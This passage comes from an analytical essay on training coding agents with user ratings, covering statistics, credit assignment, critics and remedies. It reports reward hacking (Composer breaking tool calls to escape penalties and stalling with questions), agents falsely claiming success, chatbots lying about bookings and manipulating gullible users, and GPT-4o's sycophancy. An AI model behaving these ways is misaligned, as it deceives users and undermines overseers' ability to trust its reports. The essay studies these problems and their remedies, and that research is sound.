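| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Boosted trees | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.22 | 1.87 |
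| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 2.05 |
| Claude 4 | 0.23 | 1.70 |

The language models were harsher than the users, and o3 rarely gave five stars. This probably accounts for much of their larger error, because the trained models could learn from the data that most users give high ratings, while the language models had to guess how generous users would be. Chen and colleagues also report average squared errors of 2.0 to 2.5 for the language models, which can't be right if the errors in the table are correct. An average squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, and for o3 that square is 3.5. The reported figures would make sense if they were square roots of the average squared errors.

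A predictor's harshness matters little in PPI, because the formula subtracts its average error in each arm separately. Only the predictor's correlation with user ratings affects the precision, and Claude 4's correlation of 0.23 nearly equals that of logistic regression. Using Claude 4 would reduce the ratings needed per arm from 576 to about 547, but the company would have to run it on more than 10,000 sessions in each arm.

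## Can ratings be used to train a coding agent?

A company can use ratings to train a model in several ways. The simplest is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the company keeps only the sessions rated four or five stars and trains the model to make the actions in them more probable. It can also train a reward model, or critic, to predict ratings from session records and then use it to score unrated sessions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The reward can come from a critic or directly from users' ratings, but direct ratings require a real person to rate each attempt.

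No published study appears to have trained a coding agent on end-of-session ratings by any of these routes. Anthropic and GitHub both reserve the right to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from some of their users, so companies may be doing it privately.

The closest published example is a chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can attach a heart to a message. About 0.1 percent of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts. At the 0.1 percent rate, collecting 100,000 distinct messages with hearts would take about 100 million messages. The reward model's average score for each of ten versions of the chatbot predicted how often users gave that version hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

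Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot on three rewards at once: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7 percent and a larger weight by 28 percent, or roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

Voluntary ratings can therefore change a model's behavior if there are enough of them. At a 5 percent response rate, a coding-agent company would need two million sessions to collect 100,000 ratings, about 55 times as many sessions as the OpenHands study covered. A session rating may also cover hours of work, while a heart applies to one message.

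### How little a thumb tells

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much a company can learn from each session. If a share p of thumbs point up, one thumb carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A thumb that points up 85 percent of the time carries about 0.61 bits, because the answer is usually the expected one. If only 5 percent of sessions yield a thumb, the average is 0.03 bits per session. A test that half of all attempts pass carries 1 bit every time it runs, as much as the thumbs from 33 sessions.

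These figures are upper limits because they count all the variation in a signal, including variation unrelated to the quality of the work. Suppose half of all sessions are good, and users who respond give a thumbs up to 95 percent of the good ones and 75 percent of the bad ones. Then 85 percent of ratings are still positive, but each rating carries only 0.06 bits of information about quality, or 0.003 bits per session once unrated sessions are counted. A test that gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time carries 0.53 bits, about as much as the ratings from 170 sessions.

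Sessions without a rating could also provide information, but only if the company knew how satisfaction affects whether users leave one. The comparison also treats all information as equally useful, even though no number of test runs will show that the developer wanted one export button instead of five file formats.

### One score for hundreds of actions

Even if every user gave a rating, the company would still have to work out which of the agent's actions deserved it. This is the credit assignment problem. In the login example, the developer gave four stars to a session in which the agent broke the logout button and then repaired it. Training on that rating rewards the mistake as much as the repair.

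Reinforcement learning often works this way. In one common method, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt k gets the credit

A_k = (R_k − μ) / σ

where R_k is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in attempt k then receives the same credit, whether it belongs to a useful question, an error or a later repair.

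Star ratings don't fit this formula well, because a developer usually makes a request once and rates one attempt. With one attempt, R_k equals μ, so there is nothing to compare. The company would instead have to compare the rating with a prediction of what this user would give ordinary work on this task. The OpenHands prediction model explained only about 8 percent of the variation in ratings, so much of the difference between the actual and predicted rating could reflect a generous user or an easy task.

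A session rating is a weak signal about any single action. Suppose a rating depends only on 200 equally important choices, and the agent gets each one right half the time. Each choice then has a correlation of 1/√200, or 0.07, with the rating. Detecting a correlation that small with 80 percent power takes about 1,570 ratings, nearly as many as OpenHands collected in total.

Complaints made during a session are easier to link to a specific response than a rating given at the end. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at its company. A language model classified whether each follow-up message from an engineer approved or rejected the previous response. It labelled 20 percent negative, 3.5 percent positive and the rest neutral. In conversations that failed overall, users objected to 61 percent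 of the responses, so one-star ratings for those conversations would also penalise the other 39 percent.

The Qwen Team tried several ways of training on this data. Removing whole conversations that had failed or been abandoned, which made up less than a tenth of the data, brought no significant gain. Removing every response that drew an objection lowered the average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 percent, while keeping those responses at 80 percent of the normal weight raised it to 44.4 percent. A response with one bug can still contain a lot of competent work, which is lost if the whole response is discarded.

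The best results came from a version of KTO, a method that learns from approval and disapproval without needing two answers to the same question. For each response S, it compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref:

r(S) = Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

The sum runs over all the tokens in the response. Training raises r for responses that users approved and lowers it for those they rejected, so the model moves away from rejected behaviour instead of just imitating it less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests, the model trained this way solved 59.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for a model trained simply to imitate all the conversations.

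### A critic trained on surviving code

OpenHands collects star ratings, but Wang and colleagues did not use them when they built a critic for it. They were concerned that users may discover bugs only after rating, and that a rating may reflect a surface impression or be an accidental click.

They used two outcome proxies instead. One was whether a pull request was merged, but several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and users may replace the agent's code before merging. The other was code survival, which they calculated for each work segment:

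survival = (the segment's lines in the final merged change) / (all lines the segment's commits added or modified)

Code that the user discards gets a score of 0, and code that remains intact gets 1. This assigns credit to a particular segment, but not to individual actions within it.

Wang and colleagues didn't train a critic on ratings, and a shortage of ratings can't explain that choice. About 5 percent of OpenHands sessions had a rating, while 4 percent of about 152,000 segments had a survival label and 6 percent had a merge label. Without a critic trained on ratings for comparison, their case against ratings is untested. Survival also can't score segments that produce no code.

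OpenAI's o3 labelled the other 96 percent of segments for 24 behaviours so that the critic, a small language model, could learn from them too. Thirteen are possible faults of the agent, such as skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission. Nine describe the user's reaction, including frustration and requests to undo work, and two cover outside failures such as network trouble. The critic learned to predict both these behaviours and the outcome. The behaviours are informative about the outcome. For example, the success rate, measured by code survival, was 13 percentage points lower when a user asked the agent to remove or revert something.

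Wang and colleagues measured each critic's accuracy on real outcomes by AUC, the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. They also had each critic pick the best of eight attempts at each of the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Best of eight solves the task |
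|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 to 0.48 | 45.6% |
| Merged pull requests | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merged pull requests and behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and behaviours | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmarks did no better than chance on real outcomes, which is a good reason to collect data from real users. But 0.69 is a modest score, and it comes from the best of three versions, which counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. Requiring at least half the code to survive gave 0.54, and predicting the exact share that survived gave 0.51. For merged pull requests, adding the behaviours lowered the AUC.

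The gain of 15.9 points from choosing among eight attempts is too large to be chance, but it comes to just under 5 points across all 500 tasks. Some of it may come from recognising which model made each attempt, because four came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the same critic chose among four attempts by one model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The version that predicted the exact share did slightly better than random for each model alone, but 12.3 points worse than random on the mixed attempts. That is hard to explain unless it preferred the model that failed more often, and the best critic may have had the opposite preference. Wang and colleagues instead take the results as evidence that the critic works across models.

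They also tested whether the critic could choose sessions for imitation. They fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments each and ran the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training segments | Tasks solved out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| All code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

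Compared with the original model, the critic's choice solved six more tasks and selection by actual survival solved 19 more. Both gains are smaller than the 95 percent margin for the difference between two scores, which would be about 6 percentage points, or 31 tasks, if each score came from a separate random sample of 500 tasks.

Because all the models attempted the same tasks, a fairer calculation uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. The margin is then about 1.96 · √d tasks, where d is the number of such tasks. The gain of 19 would be significant if the two models differed on no more than 94 tasks, which is possible. The gain of six would be significant only if they differed on nine or fewer, which is unlikely because language-model agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next. The result for surviving code is promising, but the critic's gain could easily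 be chance. A company that selected sessions by stars would need a much larger test than this one to find out whether the stars had helped.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do after the model responds. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become much worse.

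The speed matters because training works best on the current model's behaviour. Feedback on an older version may concern mistakes the current one no longer makes, and Jackson and colleagues expect training on it to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They say the objective is noisy even with fresh data and needs large batches before progress appears.

In the reported A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 percent less often, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. The reported results don't include sample sizes or confidence intervals, or show how much of the gain came from any one reward.

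Gains of this size would be hard to detect in ratings. Suppose 15 percent of ratings are thumbs-down and a new version reduces that share by a relative 3.13 percent, to about 14.5 percent. Detecting the change would take about 93,000 ratings in each arm by the usual formula for A/B tests, or nearly two million sessions in each arm at a 5 percent response rate. A signal that every session supplies avoids this twentyfold increase in sessions.

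The five-hour cycle also limits what the model can learn. Cursor usually receives a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but feedback about a billing fault that appears at the end of the month would arrive more than a hundred cycles later. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. An end-of-session rating has the same advantage in principle. Composer also learned to exploit several of the rewards based on user behaviour.

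Other developers have trained models on behaviour instead of ratings. Augment Code's *Reinforcement Learning from Developer Behaviors* describes a code-completion model that learned from ordinary coding work without asking for feedback. The company equates the gains to doubling the model's size. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked paid workers to compare pairs of chatbot answers. A model that read only the text predicted their preference 55 percent of the time, and one that used mouse and eye movements reached 64 percent. It is unclear whether this would work for coding sessions, because developers often look away while an agent runs.

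### Do users' complaints improve a model?

Researchers disagree about how useful conversational feedback is for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found it noisy. They used a language model to search conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs for messages in which users approved of or objected to an answer. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways.

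One method was KTO, which used only whether the user approved. In the others, a stronger model wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. It answered either randomly chosen questions or questions whose original answers had drawn a complaint, and in one version it was also given the complaint. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat, one of the collections.

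| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on approval and disapproval | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

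Training on answers that a stronger model wrote after reading the user's complaint improved both Vicuna and Mistral on MT-Bench but made both worse on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid may follow those requests less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating the stronger model, since training on its answers to random questions helped at least as much as training on its answers to questions where users had complained. Training only on whether users approved or disapproved did little for Vicuna.

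Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful but the graders miss its benefit. They inserted four kinds of error, such as a reversed condition in a program, into good answers to 500 hard questions, many about software or mathematics. A model then revised each faulty answer, with or without simulated feedback that explained the correction. Feedback raised the share of repaired answers from 86 to 96 percent for a larger model and from 49 to 81 percent for a smaller one.

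With real complaints from chat logs, the shares rose from 70 to 89 percent and from 26 to 53 percent. These figures are less reliable because a language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The test also favours the revisions whose author had read the complaint.

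Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions, the judge picked the one that fixed the problem 55 percent of the time with planted errors and 34 percent with real complaints. Otherwise it picked the one that didn't or called a tie. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of content.

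This could explain another of Liu and colleagues' results, that a reward model preferred answers written without the complaint. It explains the benchmark scores less well, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and a bias against corrected answers should have lowered both scores. Instead, training on complaints raised one and lowered the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revision at the time of answering, and they expect the same benefit from training but have not shown it.

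For coding agents, the Qwen Team's experiment is better evidence than either study, because tests determined which tasks the agent solved and no language model judged style. Training on users' reactions beat plain imitation on all five coding benchmarks, including an internal one where the share of solved tasks rose from 14.8 to 28.1 percent. The size of the gain is less certain because the team reported results from its best settings and checkpoints. With a stronger setting for the feedback, the gain on SWE-bench Verified fell from 5.6 to about 2 points.

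Differences between the users may partly explain why the Qwen Team's results differ from Liu and colleagues'. The Qwen Team's engineers were trying to finish their own work and could recognise a bad solution. One of Liu and colleagues' collections came from a site where people test chatbots, and some users there praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. A coding-agent company's users are much more like the engineers, at least in professional settings.

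### What words add to a score

A rating contains much less than the complaints in these experiments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured part of the difference by giving the revising model less and less information about the planted errors:

| Feedback | Repaired by the larger model | Repaired by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
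| How to correct it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong produced about a third of the full gain. This is the closest published equivalent of a thumbs down, but the conditions were favourable because the signal was always right, it referred to a single answer, and the model could reread that answer before trying again. A two-star rating at the end of a session with twenty answers doesn't show which answer disappointed the user, or whether any answer contained an error.

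Written feedback can also help with credit assignment. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, where one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty step, such as a list of available tools, which makes the model less likely to choose the wrong one. Cursor then trains the model, on that step only, to assign the same probabilities without the hint as it did with the hint.

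A developer's complaint could supply the content of such a hint. Unlike a one-star rating, "You overwrote my settings file" identifies the action and suggests what the agent should have done. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses complaints in a related way. It adjusts the credit for a piece of work based on the user's next message, but the main reward still comes from checking the final result.

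A company could ask users who give a low rating what went wrong. If 15 percent of raters gave a thumbs down and a third of them wrote a sentence, 100,000 sessions at a 5 percent response rate would yield 250 explanations. That is too few to train a model on directly, but a team could read them all in a day or two and turn the common complaints into tests that it could run as often as it liked.

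## What happens when an agent is trained to please the people who rate it?

Training an agent on user ratings makes whatever earns high ratings more common, including behaviour that earns them because users misjudge it. As a result, ratings that were a fair guide to the agent's work before training can become a poor guide afterwards. If a company only observes ratings, users' mistakes distort its averages but don't change the agent.

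Liang and colleagues saw signs of this in their shopping chatbots. They gave each participant's decision a score of −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Immediate ratings correlated with these scores among people who used the chatbot trained on ratings given after an outcome, but there was no significant correlation (p = 0.47) among people who used the one trained on immediate ratings. The latter group's average score was −0.16, worse than buying nothing. With about 100 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

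Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a behaviour more common. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model trained on people's preferences. Let g be 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, r the reward, and β the strength of the training. For an idealised version of the usual method, the change in the behaviour's frequency is

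P_after(g = 1) − P_before(g = 1) = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the right-hand side describes the model's responses before training. The behaviour spreads if it is over-represented among highly rewarded responses, whether or not it helps anyone.

Suppose an agent sometimes can't get a test to pass. Before training, it admits this in 90 percent of those sessions and falsely claims success in the other 10 percent. Users rate the sessions with an admission 3 stars on average and those with a false claim 3.5, because some users don't check the claim.

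| Strength of training (β) | Share of false claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 94% |

Ratings could still be a sensible guide overall, since users might give real successes 4.5 stars. But on tasks the agent can't solve, training can only shift it between two ways of failing, toward the one users rate higher. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for picking the best of several attempts. If a critic that predicts star ratings is used to pick from eight attempts at this task, it will select a false claim whenever there is one, which is 57 percent of the time.

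### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

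The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

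OpenAI therefore didn't blame the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It described them as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It didn't publish how heavily it weighted the new reward or the results of training without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

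In A/B tests before release, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If this one did too, the company was partly evaluating the model with the same signal it had used to train it. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings through flattery would pass such a test more easily than an honest one.

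### How an agent can produce missing data

Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions. In a post, Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. AI Beat covered the post in *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026).

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

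Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. (Cursor hasn't published its actual rewards.) An honest attempt then gets 2s − 1 on average, while a broken call contributes nothing because the example is discarded. Breaking the call is therefore better whenever s is below one half. The agent can learn to do this without ever being rewarded for it, because training makes ordinary attempts at hard tasks less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so actions that escape the penalty become more probable.

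Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, just as a failed attempt does, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

Here the agent removed the evidence, whereas in earlier examples ratings were missing because of what users did. It removed the evidence where it would have been worst, so the data were missing not at random. An agent trained on session ratings would have a similar incentive, because it would gain if unhappy users left before the rating prompt.

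Suppose that users would give five stars in 7,000 of 10,000 sessions and two stars in the other 3,000, and that 5 percent of those who see the rating prompt answer it.

| | Everyone sees the prompt | Half of the dissatisfied users leave first |
|---|---|---|
| Five-star ratings | 350 | 350 |
| Two-star ratings | 150 | 75 |
| Average rating | 4.10 | 4.47 |
| Average if everyone had answered | 4.10 | 4.10 |

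To reach 4.47 by satisfying more users, the agent would have to satisfy 82 percent of them instead of 70. Driving people away before they rate the session could be much easier. OpenHands shows the rating prompt only when the agent stops, so an agent that kept running on a hopeless task until the user closed the browser would never receive a rating. There is no published case of a coding agent learning to do this, or of one training on session ratings at all.

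Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

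Cursor reported that Composer's edits remained in the codebase more often after training. This code survival rate can rise because the edits are better or because the agent attempts fewer difficult ones, so it needs to be reported with the number of edits attempted.

### Convincing evaluators and targeting users

Two experiments from 2024 tested what happens when models train on flawed approval. The models were far weaker than today's coding agents, so the results are better evidence about the incentive than about how often current agents act on it.

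*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used ten students with Python experience as its programming evaluators. They had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on about 2.4 simple tests per program. The training imitated this by rewarding a small coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

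After the agent was trained, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. They accepted 47.9 percent of incorrect programs, up from 29.6 percent. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although those tests weren't used in training. The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

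When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on true correctness, it solved more problems and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the damage. A developer with a real project has more than ten minutes to find a fault, but may be asked for a star rating before ten minutes have passed.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users through repeated rounds of KTO, the method the Qwen Team later applied to engineers' reactions. One chatbot had a tool for booking travel, which returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip,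 or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

Another chatbot gave simulated users advice on their personal problems. Only 2 percent of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

The experiment shows that feedback from a small group can train a model to treat that group differently. It can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, because the researchers built the flaw into the simulated feedback. The result could matter for coding agents if a few people supply many of the ratings, as seems to have happened on OpenHands. An agent that could recognise frequent raters from its memory of past sessions might learn to take special care with them, which would raise the average rating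 without helping anyone else.

More recent models show similar effects, though some are small. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social-media users. For one model, false information in social-media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent as its posts became more popular. The other model's posts contained less false information after training.

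The sales result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the 6.3 percent gain in sales and the 14 percent rise in misrepresentation come from different training methods. The 14 percent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of sales pitches, or about three more per 1,024 products. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, so the simulated approval did carry over to humans.

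### How much do people reward agreement?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that the common explanation of sycophancy is too simple. According to that explanation, people like agreement and models learn this from users' ratings.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

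The results depended heavily on who was choosing. When users made invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Users of a coding agent are more like the Arena's visitors in that they judge answers to their own requests. But they also have to work with the resulting code, which gives them a reason to welcome a correction.

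Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came later, when OLMo 3 was trained on rewards that a program can verify and its rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 percent. Replacing ratings with automatic tests therefore doesn't guarantee less sycophancy.

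These findings don't show that session ratings are safe to train on. The models in these studies learned from fixed collections of preferences, whereas Composer trains repeatedly on reactions to its own latest behaviour, which gives it more chances to find a weakness in the reward. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a weak average preference can also become a strong habit if the training is strong enough. But the studies do make it less likely that ordinary users' preference for agreement is the main danger, since Composer's tricks came from the way Cursor turned behaviour into rewards, not from flattery.

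### Whether the remedies work

Cursor's fix for broken tool calls suggests counting sessions without a rating instead of discarding them. Suppose the company gives each of them the value c. With propensity π and rating y, the expected reward is

π · y + (1 − π) · c

Making a rating more likely raises the reward if y is above c and lowers it if y is below c. With c = 3, the agent gains by keeping users who would give one or two stars from rating. With c = 1, it never gains by preventing a rating, but it gains from every extra rating above one star, so it may learn to ask users for stars instead of doing better work.

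When training Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues treated every message without a heart as a zero, which rewarded the chatbot for getting users to react at all. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained versions said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
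|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

For a coding agent, it would be safer to count only some unrated sessions as failures, such as those where the user left while the agent was still running. The company could also ask for the rating at a time the agent can't influence.

Giving ratings a small weight is another remedy, and Han and colleagues recommend tuning that weight. They report visible reward hacking only at the larger weight, where the chatbot sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn. But the smaller weight still produced more than 60 percent of the larger weight's increase in goodbyes, with about a third of its gain in hearts. Helpfulness fell only a quarter as much. A small weight therefore limits the damage to other goals, but it may do little against a trick that barely harms them.

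Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A coding company could count a five-star rating only if the code passes tests that the agent hasn't seen. The agent then couldn't make up for broken code with a charming summary, although it could still exploit anything the tests didn't check. Williams and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which was harder to detect.

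A company that knows which behaviour it wants to prevent can penalise that behaviour directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a behaviour from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example of the failed test, deducting half a star for every false claim would keep the share of false claims at 10 percent. This requires a reliable detector, which is feasible for claims about tests because the log contains the test results. Detecting a vague quality such as excessive reassurance is much harder.

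Waiting until users have seen the outcome addresses the cause of their rating errors, but it is slow. Liang and colleagues avoided most of the delay by having a language model simulate the outcomes, which their simulated users saw before rating. The chatbot can't improve such a rating by raising false hopes, provided its claims don't influence the simulation. For the billing program that failed on 30 April, a company could run the code with the clock set forward and show the developer the missed charges before asking for a rating. That would catch faults that appear in the simulated month, but not those that depend on how real customers behave.

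Evaluations that play no part in training can catch some of what remains, if they cover the right behaviour. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots. Adding safety data to the training improved the chatbots' scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harm. Evaluations therefore need to include sessions like the ones in training, with the same kinds of users and the same opportunities to win approval by behaving badly. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

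Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a safeguard. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who are trying to finish their work will notice that something is wrong. Cursor can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve its training. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

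The GPT-4o case partly supports them, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release, partly through user feedback. But users in the earlier A/B test had seemed to like the same model, so what a company learns from users depends on how it asks and what it measures. Cursor's argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but in both of Composer's cases it didn't until engineers changed the reward. Cursor's published chart of the second case shows how often Composer edited code across many sessions, which no individual user could have seen.

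## Can ratings reveal misaligned behaviour?

A coding agent's behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what the user asked for or would accept, or when it harms someone else during the user's task. Users can only give an agent a low rating for behaviour they know about and dislike, so a company that relies on ratings will learn about some kinds of misaligned behaviour but not others.

| What the user knows | Example | Likely effect on the rating |
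|---|---|---|
| Sees it before rating | The agent deletes work that the user had told it to keep | Lower, if the user answers |
| Finds out later | The agent reports a successful upload, and the file turns out to be missing the next day | None, or a low rating for a later session |
| Never finds out | The agent opens a file of passwords that it didn't need | None |
| Welcomes it, while others bear the harm | The agent gets data from a paid service without paying | None, or higher |

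Users never see most of the security flaws in an agent's code. They may also welcome flattery, although then they bear the harm themselves.

### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The sessions came from 1,639 public repositories and ran from September 2024 to April 2026. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed the episodes it found, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass it discarded nearly half of them, mostly because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent genuine.

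| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that a deployment had succeeded |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that used to work |
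| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for an error in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed code when asked a question |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one episode can be of several kinds.

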